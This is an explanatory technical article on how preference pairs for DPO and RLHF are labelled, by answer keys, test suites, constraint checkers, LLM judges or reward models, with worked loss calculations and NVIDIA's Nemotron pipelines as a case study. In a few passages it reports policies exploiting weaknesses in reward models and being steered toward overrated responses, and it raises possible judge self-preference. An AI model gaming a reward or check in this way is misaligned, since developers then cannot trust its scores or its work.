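# Labelling preference pairs with ground truth or with a reward model

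## Preference triplets and the training methods that use them

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between responses. This stage comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, describes the typical sequence after pretraining as supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. Each training example in the DPO stage is a preference triplet, which consists of a prompt, a response marked "chosen" and another marked "rejected". Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

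Each preference pair needs a label that marks which response is preferred. Some prompts come with ground truth, which is information independent of any judge that settles whether a response is right, such as the known answer to a sum or a set of tests for a program. For the many prompts without it, developers rely on a judge. This is often a reward model, a second model trained to give each response a numerical score that predicts how much people would prefer it. One dataset can contain both kinds of label. They go wrong in different ways, but the standard training method treats them identically.

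### One triplet in full

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A shop sells pencils at three for £1.20. What do ten pencils cost? |
| Chosen | One pencil costs £1.20 ÷ 3 = £0.40, so ten cost £4.00. |
| Rejected | Ten pencils is about three packs, so they cost 3 × £1.20 = £3.60. |

A short program, called a verifier, can assign this label. It extracts the final figure from each response, compares it with the stored answer of £4.00, and marks the matching response as chosen.

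The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) makes the opposite point with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which has no answer key. The record for two such poems has the same fields, and one poem still has to go in the "chosen" field.

Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the rejected one. Both responses may be wrong, or both right, and the policy can still learn something from the pair. A label error is therefore a triplet whose chosen response is worse than its rejected one, however good or bad both are.

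### Why train on comparisons at all

The obvious alternative is to write good answers and have the model imitate them, which is what supervised fine-tuning does. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper, identified a flaw in relying on imitation alone. The training objective rewards the model for assigning high probability to the human-written text, and it draws no distinction between serious errors, such as an invented fact, and trivial ones. The policies that OpenAI trained on human comparisons wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the original human-written ones. (Some of the advantage was length: at 6.7 billion parameters, length differences accounted for about a third of the gap between the comparison-trained and imitation-trained models.)

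Comparisons are also easier to get. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that people can often judge which of two responses is better more easily than an expert can write a good one, and Lambert extends the point to AI judges. This is convincing for poems and summaries, but less obviously true of a long calculation with one bad step, where finding the error can take as much work as doing the calculation. A rejected response also provides an example of what to avoid, which a good answer alone does not.

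### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward-model loss

Training on comparisons needs a rule that connects "A beat B" to some quantity a computer can adjust. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

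$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score on the same prompt. The formula also allows for disagreement between labellers, which occurs in practice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

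A reward model is a network that estimates those hidden scores. Developers typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on triplets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the model scores the chosen response 1.5 points higher, the loss is 0.20. If it has them the wrong way round by the same amount, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the two scores towards the order on the label.

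To train InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected the data for this step as rankings. For each prompt, a labeller from a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, which overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one training item.

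### The DPO loss, with numbers

The InstructGPT method then needed reinforcement learning to improve the policy using the reward model's scores. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Their starting point is the usual goal of that second step: earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. For any reward function this problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, all divided by a normalising term $Z(x)$. Write $g(y)$ for a response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Solving the equation for the reward then gives

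$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so it cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_c) - \beta\, g(y_r)\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

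Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the whole response $y$ given the prompt $x$. The term $\beta\, g(y)$ measures how much more likely the response has become since training began, and serves as an implicit reward. The loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected one's.

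Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight between 0 and 1 scales the update, and it is larger when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. The table uses the pencil triplet with $\beta = 0.1$ and invented but plausible log-probabilities.

| Situation | Log-prob. of £4.00 answer | Log-prob. of £3.60 answer | Marked chosen | Loss | Weight |
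|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training (policy = reference) | −40 | −38 | £4.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| After some updates | −38 | −41 | £4.00 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Same policy, label swapped | −38 | −41 | £3.60 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Both answers less likely | −42 | −43 | £4.00 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

At the start of training, the policy assigns the wrong answer about seven times the probability of the right one. The loss is still 0.69, as it is for every triplet at that point, because the policy is identical to the reference model. In the second row, the right answer has gained 2 units of log-probability and the wrong one has lost 3. The implicit rewards are now +0.2 and −0.3, and the gap of 0.5 between them lowers the loss.

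In the last row, the right answer has become about seven times less likely than it was at the start, yet the loss has improved because the wrong answer's probability fell further. Lambert describes this as a common pattern in DPO training. One suggestion is that the lost probability goes to text that appears in neither response, though the practical effect is not well understood.

### The loss contains no term for how the label was made

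The DPO loss takes a prompt, two responses and their order. A triplet therefore produces the same gradient whether a verifier checked the order against a known answer or a reward model scored one response 0.01 higher than the other. The weight in the table varies from pair to pair, but it depends on the policy's probabilities, not on how reliable the label is.

The swapped row shows what happens when a policy that has begun to learn the right answer is trained on a mistaken label. DPO gives the mislabelled pair a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.38 if the label were correct, because it gives more weight to pairs where the policy and label disagree. This is sensible when the labels are right, but it amplifies the effect of wrong ones, which can only be corrected by other, better-labelled triplets on similar prompts.

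Some variants of DPO soften this. Conservative DPO, in Lambert's summary, assumes that a set percentage of the labels are wrong, and another variant requires the chosen response to win by more than a set offset. Meta tried something similar when training the reward model for Llama 2, adding a margin to the loss based on the strength of each preference, but dropped it for Llama 3 when the gains shrank. A single assumed error rate still treats a label based on a checked sum the same as a guess about which poem is better. To treat them differently, a developer has to record where each label came from and use that information in training, and plain DPO has no term for it.

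### Where labels come from

The first preference labels came from people. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compared pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour, and these comparisons replaced the reward that the environment would normally supply. Researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019, and InstructGPT made it standard in 2022. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent.

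Because of that price gap, developers moved to LLM-as-judge, in which they prompt a language model with instructions, the question and both responses, and ask for a written verdict of A, B or a tie. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was an early large-scale case, in which a model picked the response that better fitted a written principle. By the time DPO caught on among open developers in late 2023, model-made labels were the norm for public preference datasets.

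Using a reward model as the judge is simpler still. The model scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score wins, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) define it in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. But the reward model must first be trained on comparisons, so its labels extend earlier human or AI judgements to new text.

Verifiers can label responses without human or model judgment if the prompt allows a check. They match final answers, run code against tests, or confirm a stated constraint, such as a goldfish poem in which every sentence must begin with the letter g. Lambert and colleagues used checkable differences to test reward models, pairing correct code with a buggy version of the same program and recording which one got the higher score. Developers also combine label sources within one pipeline. For Nemotron-4 340B in 2024, NVIDIA used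 ground truth for some prompts and a judge for the rest.

A few datasets label pairs without a judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO data behind OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs. The developers labelled another 125,000 by a rule of thumb, which Lambert explains. They took the chosen response from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B, without comparing the two texts. They assumed that the larger model usually writes the better answer.

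### Labelling stored pairs and scoring live

A reward model can do two quite different jobs, and the same word, "reward", covers both.

In its first job, the reward model labels stored pairs of responses. It scores each response once, and the developer keeps only which one scored higher, so scores of 2.1 and 2.0 would produce the same triplet as scores of 9 and −3. The reward model is no longer needed after that. Its mistakes remain in the dataset as a fixed number of label errors, which anyone can audit later.

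The other use of a reward model is to score new responses during reinforcement learning. In InstructGPT, the policy repeatedly wrote responses to prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to earn higher scores. The size of the scores affects this training, as well as their order. The responses also change as the policy changes, and training steers the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model overrates. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. A stored dataset avoids this feedback loop because its responses don't change in response to the scores.

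Online versions of DPO sample new responses from the current policy and label them during training, which restores part of the reinforcement learning loop. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons, and says one likely reason is that DPO's stored responses come from earlier or different models. The usual remedy is to use on-policy responses, which are sampled from the model being trained.

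Plain offline DPO remains in use because it is simple and takes little compute. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes a single pass of 140 updates with 128 pairs each, or about 18,000 triplets. For scoring responses during training, developers increasingly use verifiers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, says that developers working on reasoning and agents with checkable rewards often skip preference tuning and use a verifier to score responses as the policy produces them. If this practice spreads, more of the triplets that developers still collect will come from prompts whose responses no verifier can check, and a judge will supply more of the labels.

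## How the Nemotron-4 340B pipeline chose between the two kinds of label

In 2024 the chipmaker NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B, an open language model with 340 billion parameters. Its training data contained both kinds of label, which NVIDIA called "Ground-Truth-as-a-Judge" and "Reward-Model-as-Judge" in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). NVIDIA trains its recent models differently, but this recipe is an example of choosing between the two labels prompt by prompt.

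The Nemotron-4 340B team used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for the reward model. Language models generated over 98% of the data for supervised and preference fine-tuning.

Take two invented prompts:

- **Railcard:** A train ticket costs £18. A railcard takes a third off. What do four tickets cost with the railcard?
- **Compost:** Explain to a beginner how to start a compost heap.

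### Where the prompts came from

NVIDIA used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI, to write many of the prompts. For open questions, according to the 2024 report, the team collected 3,000 topics by asking Mixtral for broad topics and then subtopics, and adding some by hand. Mixtral wrote questions on each topic, then revised them to add detail because its first attempts were usually very short. Maths and coding problems started from keywords instead, about 17,000 for maths and 12,000 for Python.

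Other prompts came from real users, through LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, and ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had posted online. NVIDIA removed potentially unsafe LMSYS requests from the supervised data but kept them in the preference data so that the policy could learn to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. To create longer conversations, NVIDIA also took opening questions from ShareGPT and had its own intermediate models write a reply and a follow-up question.

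The railcard problem is in the style of GSM8K, a dataset of school-level word problems. NVIDIA took prompts from the training sets of GSM8K and of MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Both datasets include the answers.

The team also made prompts with constraints that a program can check. They picked synthetic prompts at random and added an instruction to each from a list of templates. For example, adding "Your response should have three paragraphs" to the compost prompt would give it a checkable constraint and change how the team labelled its responses.

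### Sampling several responses

For each prompt, NVIDIA generated responses from several intermediate models picked at random. It had these models because it was aligning Nemotron while pretraining was still running. Mixtral generated the first round of training data, which NVIDIA used to fine-tune an unfinished version of the 340B base model. The resulting chat model surpassed Mixtral, so NVIDIA used it to generate the data for the next round. According to the report, using several models gave the policy more varied responses to learn from.

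The team built harder pairs by sampling repeatedly from the model that scored best on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4-Turbo grades. Two answers from the same strong model are likely to be close in quality, so the policy has to learn finer distinctions, but the pairs are also harder to label correctly.

Suppose the railcard prompt now has four responses, with final answers of £48, £48, £24 and £54. The compost prompt also has four, all readable and none obviously wrong.

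### The routing rule

The Nemotron-4 340B pipeline labelled preference pairs with ground truth where it existed and with a judge everywhere else. Most prompts had no objective answer, so the judge labelled most of the pairs.

The choice of label depended on whether a prompt came with a way to check responses, not on whether its subject has right answers. The Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report mentions no stored answers for the maths problems that Mixtral wrote from keywords, and no tests for the Python problems. If there were none, a judge labelled those pairs too, even though both kinds of problem have right and wrong answers.

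### Labels from a stored answer or a program

Where ground truth existed, NVIDIA marked a correct response as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Four £18 tickets at a third off cost £48, and two of the four sampled responses give that answer. The £24 response is wrong because it charges a third of the price instead of taking a third off, and the £54 response is wrong because it takes off a quarter. The prompt, one correct response and one incorrect response form a triplet. If all four responses were correct, or all four were incorrect, there would be no pair, so prompts that are very easy or very hard for the sampled models yield none.

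Constraint checks work the same way but establish less about which response is better. With the three-paragraph instruction attached, a Python program can count the paragraphs in each compost response, but it can't judge the advice. Thin advice in three paragraphs would therefore be preferred to excellent advice in four. Training on that pair would correctly reward following the instruction, but it would also reward worse advice about compost.

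Ground-truth answers can also be wrong. NVIDIA found that 13 of the 30 reference answers in MT-Bench's reasoning, maths and coding categories were incorrect. It used MT-Bench for evaluation, not to label training data, but the report describes no similar audit of the GSM8K or MATH answers.

### Asking an LLM judge twice

The original compost prompt has no answer key, so a judge has to choose between the responses. In the early rounds, the judge was a language model that NVIDIA did not name. NVIDIA told it to compare qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to give a short explanation before its verdict. It was also told to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names.

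The team showed the judge each pair twice, swapping the responses the second time, rather than relying on the instruction about order. They kept the triplet only if the same response won both times. If the judge picked whichever compost response came first, it would choose a different response after the swap, and NVIDIA would discard the pair.

Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts removes every label from a judge that always picks the first response, since its two verdicts always conflict. It helps less when the judge is unsure. A judge that tossed a coin would agree with itself on half the pairs, and half of those labels would be wrong. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its two verdicts err independently, 52% of the pairs remain and 69% of their labels are correct (0.36 ÷ 0.52). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the judge reads the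 same two texts both times. A judge biased towards long answers will pick the longer one in either position, so the check will keep that label.

### The switch to a reward model

In later rounds, NVIDIA replaced the LLM judge with its own reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, because the reward model was more accurate on RewardBench, a test of reward models by Lambert and colleagues. On the chat comparisons where the responses are hardest to tell apart, the reward model scored 0.87 and the judge scored 0.54. NVIDIA argues that these comparisons matter most when ranking responses for training.

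The team built the reward model on Nemotron-4-340B-Base, the same base model as the policy. They replaced its final layer with one that outputs five numbers, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA says in the model card that training took two passes over HelpSteer2, a dataset of 10,000 human-annotated response pairs. Unlike the Bradley–Terry training described earlier, this method trains the model to predict the ratings that people gave each response, not which response won. NVIDIA found that this better separated real helpfulness from length.

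The score recommended in the card is a weighted sum of the five ratings, in which a higher verbosity rating lowers the score. The table applies those weights to invented ratings for two compost responses, on the usual scale of 0 to 4.

| Attribute | Weight | Response P | Response Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
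| Complexity | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Score** | | **5.69** | **4.99** |

Response P becomes the chosen one. Slightly more than half of its lead comes from correctness, and the rest from being less wordy.

Reward-model labelling needs fewer calls. Ranking four responses takes four scores, whereas having an LLM judge compare all six pairs in both orders takes twelve verdicts. Order also can't affect the result, because the reward model scores each response separately. But the switch removed a safeguard, since the pipeline had dropped any pair for which the LLM judge returned a tie or inconsistent verdicts. Two scores almost always differ at least slightly, and the Nemotron-4 340B report mentions no minimum gap, so pairs of nearly equal quality may have been kept.

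A reward model built on the same base model as the policy could favour responses from Nemotron's own intermediate models. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes no test for this self-preference in its account of the labelling or in its evaluations.

### How NVIDIA trained on the labels

The first stage was a single pass of DPO over 160,000 triplets, or 625 updates of 256 triplets each. For prompts without ground truth, NVIDIA also used the reward model to select triplets whose chosen response was good in itself, not just better than the rejected one. This filter would apply to the compost triplet but not to the railcard triplet. It was not an independent check on triplets that the reward model had labelled, because the same inflated score could make a response win the comparison and pass the filter.

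The team wanted good chosen responses because it had changed the loss. During DPO, the likelihoods of both responses fell steadily while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen response was high-quality. Longer training also led to overfitting, and an improvement on one benchmark usually came with a decline on another. To counter this, NVIDIA added a supervised term for the chosen response:

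$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The extra term penalises any fall in the chosen response's likelihood. NVIDIA considered it especially helpful because the responses in its dataset did not come from the reference model, so the policy could easily drift away from them. But the term also trains the policy to imitate every chosen response, including poor ones chosen only because the alternative was worse.

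The team searched values of λ, the weight on the supervised term, between 0.00001 and 0.001. It also searched small values of β, which scales how hard DPO pushes on each response. These ran from 0.0003 to 0.003, far below the 0.1 in the earlier pencil example. With β at 0.001 and a DPO weight of 0.5, DPO pushes on the chosen response's log-probability with a strength of 0.0005. If both terms use the log-probability of the whole response, the supervised term adds between 2% and 200% of that. The team reports that the term helped keep the policy close to the preference data, but gives no likelihoods with and without it.

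NVIDIA then ran three more rounds on a set of 300,000 triplets, with a looser quality filter and a new loss that used the size of the reward gap as well as its direction. The supervised term stayed, with λ fixed at 0.00001. Each round started from the previous round's model, which also became the new reference model. The scores changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
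|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths, %) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions, % of prompts) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| HumanEval (coding, %) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |

DPO itself barely changed these numbers. The large jump came one round later, on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. These results can't separate the effect of the verifier from that of the reward model, because the team reported no version trained on only one kind of label. The later rounds also changed the loss, the dataset and the filter together. In addition, NVIDIA took its constraint templates from the paper that introduced IFEval, so the policy had been trained on the kinds of instruction in the test.

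### What NVIDIA documents now

NVIDIA's 2026 developer guide, *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, describes a much simpler pipeline in which one model, Nemotron 3 Nano, both writes and judges the answers. It answers each prompt twice, once at a high sampling temperature, which makes the wording more random, and once at a low one. In a third call, the model must return A or B to indicate which answer is more helpful and correct, and that answer becomes the chosen response.

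The guide has no ground-truth branch, so the railcard problem would go to the judge along with the compost question. It also doesn't swap the order of the responses, which is a weakness here because response A is always the high-temperature answer. A judge biased towards the first position would systematically teach the policy to prefer the more random answer. The guide is a worked example with a default of 100 records, though, not the recipe for one of NVIDIA's own models.

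For those, NVIDIA now relies mainly on scoring responses live during reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) does describe a DPO experiment, with about 50,000 pairs from 2,000 maths and science problems. The team labelled the pairs by correctness and by whether a response tried to call an unavailable tool. The loss again included a supervised term. Fifty updates raised accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 80.9% to 84.6%. On a harder science test, the share of responses with calls to unavailable tools fell from 8.3% to 0.7%. NVIDIA still left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had performed comparably.

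NVIDIA kept the routing rule after it stopped using the triplets. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it sends each response to the verifier or reward model that matches its task. Programs run competitive-programming solutions against tests. The division is less clear for maths, because the team had an LLM judge check the answers when training a specialised reasoning model. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a November report on a small conversational model, also combines verifiable rewards with a reward model, and describes no DPO stage.

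For open-ended prompts, the judge is now a generative reward model, which reasons in words about two responses before scoring them. Because it reads both at once, their order matters again, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes judging every response twice in different positions. The reward model and the policy can also share a base model again. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA built the reward model on a fine-tuned version of Ultra after finding that more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly a smaller or less capable one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* does acknowledge the risk of self-preference in a different setting, where Google's Gemma 4 both translated and graded pretraining documents for Nemotron 3.5 Super and so may have favoured its own translations.

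## Labelling pairs with a known answer, a test or a human-written response

"Ground truth" has two meanings in work on preference data, and NVIDIA has used both. In the Nemotron-4 340B pipeline, it means an answer key or a checking program. In *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on NVIDIA's training toolkit, it means a full human-written response. That response becomes the chosen one, and the model's response to the same prompt becomes the rejected one.

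The resulting triplets look the same, but their labels are justified differently. An answer key determines whether a final answer is right. A human-written response gives a correct label only if it is better than the model's, and the simplest version of the method includes no check for this.

### Sorting responses into two pools

Researchers with an answer key can sample several responses to a prompt and use a verifier to sort them into correct and incorrect pools. They then draw one response at random from each pool and mark the correct one as chosen. If either pool is empty, they skip the prompt. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and NuminaMath, a large collection of maths problems.

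The number of usable pairs depends on how hard each prompt is for the model. If each of $n$ responses is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a prompt fails to give a pair only when all the responses are right or all are wrong:

$$P(\text{usable pair}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate on the prompt | 4 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
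| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 30% or 70% | 75% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With eight samples, a prompt that the model gets right 30% of the time has about a 94% chance of giving a pair. At a 2% success rate, the chance is about 15%, and raising it to 50% takes roughly 35 samples. The formula is symmetric, so very easy prompts waste as many samples as very hard ones.

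A dataset's average success rate is a poor guide to how many of its problems will give a pair. The Llama model started with 34% accuracy on NuminaMath's test problems. If every problem had that success rate, eight samples would give a pair for 96% of them. In practice, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped roughly half the problems in each batch, and when they mixed maths with open-ended chat, they used twice as many maths prompts to compensate. They probably had to skip so many because success rates vary widely between problems. If half the problems had a 2% success rate and half had 66%, the average would also be 34%, but eight samples would give a pair for only 56% of them.

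### Answer matching mostly fails right answers

A maths verifier finds the final answer in the response, often by looking for a box that the prompt asked for. It then puts the answer into a standard form and compares it with the stored answer as text, a number or an algebraic expression. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes this kind of verifier as a large set of hand-written equivalence rules. The verifier misses any equivalence that the rules don't cover, so it can reject "3 hours" when the stored answer is "180 minutes".

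The errors are therefore mostly right answers marked wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, where answers come in more forms, they rejected 42% to 65% of right answers.

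Many of these failures are unrelated to mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known answers in ways that can't change their meaning and ran four widely used checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. One of them, the Math-Verify library that Lanchantin and colleagues used, accepted 79.9% in its default configuration, and 93% of its failures came from whitespace and punctuation. A response to the railcard problem might pass if it ends in "£48" but fail if a full stop follows. These percentages don't estimate error rates in real use, because models don't produce such rewrites in the same proportions. But saying only that answers were checked with Math-Verify is an incomplete description, because two configurations of the library disagreed on half of the pairs.

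Xin also found a checker that passed wrong answers. It allowed numbers to differ by one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. The same checker returned no verdict on about 13% of the harmless rewrites. A pipeline that discards those responses loses a few samples, but one that counts a crash as a failure puts right answers into the incorrect pool.

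### Unit tests mostly pass wrong programs

A code verifier runs the program on stored inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A wrong program passes if no test reaches the faulty part. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks with hand-written checks. The auditors deleted one block of changes from the correct patch for each task. In 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete patch still got full marks. They also audited τ²-bench, which checks an agent's work partly by comparing a database with its expected final state. In 24 of 146 tasks, an agent that did nothing passed this comparison.

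Writing more tests helps, but the new tests also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. In another study, a language model wrote extra tests to close gaps in existing suites, and 61.9% of the time the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct patch.

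Tests can also be too strict from the start. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark in which coding agents rebuild old software. While building it, the researchers found 28 defects in their own verifiers, of which 24 caused correct work to fail and only 2 let incorrect work pass. Some accuracy thresholds were impossible to meet while following the specification. The researchers had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases, which is a reason to distrust any verifier whose failures nobody has read.

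### Constraint checks

For instructions such as "use at least three paragraphs", the verifier is usually a small function, with a few settings, that counts or searches for something in the text. *CAPITU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark, compares 100 verdicts from such programs with those of a person who hadn't seen them. They agreed on 92, and in the other 8 the program failed a response that the person passed. Two of these disagreements came from the word "nos", which the program counted as a first-person pronoun although it meant "in the". Five came from a bullet-list checker that required a minimum number of items the prompt never mentioned. With only 100 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%.

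The hidden minimum is more worrying for preference data than an impossible constraint. That checker would consistently label longer lists as preferred, although no user had asked for them. When a constraint is impossible, every response fails and the pipeline skips the prompt. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gives examples of impossible constraints from IFEval, the benchmark whose paper supplied NVIDIA's constraint templates. One prompt requires the "#" character at least four times, but the checking function can count only the letters a to z. Another asks the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas.

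Developers increasingly have language models write these functions, and the functions can be too literal. In *CCTU* (2026), a model-written check for Markdown formatting required a heading, a list and emphasis in the same response, until human annotators changed it to accept any one of them. Checking other constraints, such as a friendly tone, requires a language model. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), existing verifiers built on GPT-4.1 had either a false-pass rate or a false-failure rate of around 10%.

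### How wrong verdicts get into the pairs

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of a rule-based checker marking a correct answer wrong. The problem was to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, when each has it with probability 1/5. The stored answer is 448/15625, and the model answered 0.028672, which is the same number.

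Suppose we sample eight responses to this problem. Four give the correct answer as a fraction, two give it as a decimal, and two are wrong. The checker accepts only the fraction, so it puts four responses in the correct pool and four in the incorrect pool. Half of the incorrect pool is actually correct, so a rejected response drawn at random from it has an even chance of being a correct solution. If it is, DPO lowers the probability of that whole solution, including the working. Strictly, this is a label error only if the decimal response was better than the fraction response it was paired with. If they were equally good, the triplet teaches an unintended preference for fractions.

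Suppose that all eight responses are right and one of them uses a decimal. The prompt should yield no pair, but the checker fails the decimal and creates a pair whose rejected response is correct. If a checker fails 10% of right answers at random, it creates such pairs on 57% of the prompts that the policy always gets right. The real figure would be lower, because failures tend to cluster within a prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's failures on eight responses to the same question.

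The table extends this to whole pools. It assumes an answer checker that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, and a test suite that passes 5% of wrong programs and fails no right ones.

| Success rate | Share of incorrect pool that is right (answer checker) | Share of correct pool that is wrong (test suite) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 71% |
| 10% | 1% | 31% |
| 30% | 4% | 10% |
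| 50% | 9% | 5% |
| 90% | 47% | 0.6% |

A strict verifier does the most harm on easy prompts, and a lenient one on hard prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a checker had failed, which found that 38.5% were correct. A simple precaution would be to drop prompts where seven of the eight responses fall into the same pool, since the remaining response is the most likely to be mislabelled.

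Nearly all of the errors in answer matching are correct responses marked as incorrect, so a developer can also keep the rules and have a small language model re-examine only the responses that the rules reject. Replacing the rules altogether with a language model is riskier. On 500 maths problems in the *Noisy Rewards* experiments, the rule-based checker failed 52 right answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model used as the verifier failed 81 right answers and passed 168 wrong ones.

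The worst case is an error in the answer key, which puts every right response in the incorrect pool. Only a response that reaches the same wrong answer can then be chosen, so each triplet from that prompt is backwards. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark. Lanchantin and colleagues removed synthetic problems from their maths data to avoid such errors.

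### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Even a perfect verifier can pass a response that has errors in the parts it doesn't check. For example, a response to the railcard problem might say, "Four tickets cost £72. The railcard takes a third off, and a third of £72 is £48, so they cost £48." A third of £72 is £24, so the explanation is wrong, but the verifier passes the response because the final answer is right. That response might then be preferred to one with clear and correct working that has a mistake in the last multiplication.

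Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning and not just correct answers. By that standard, the 99% figure overstates the precision of answer matching, because it counts only final answers.

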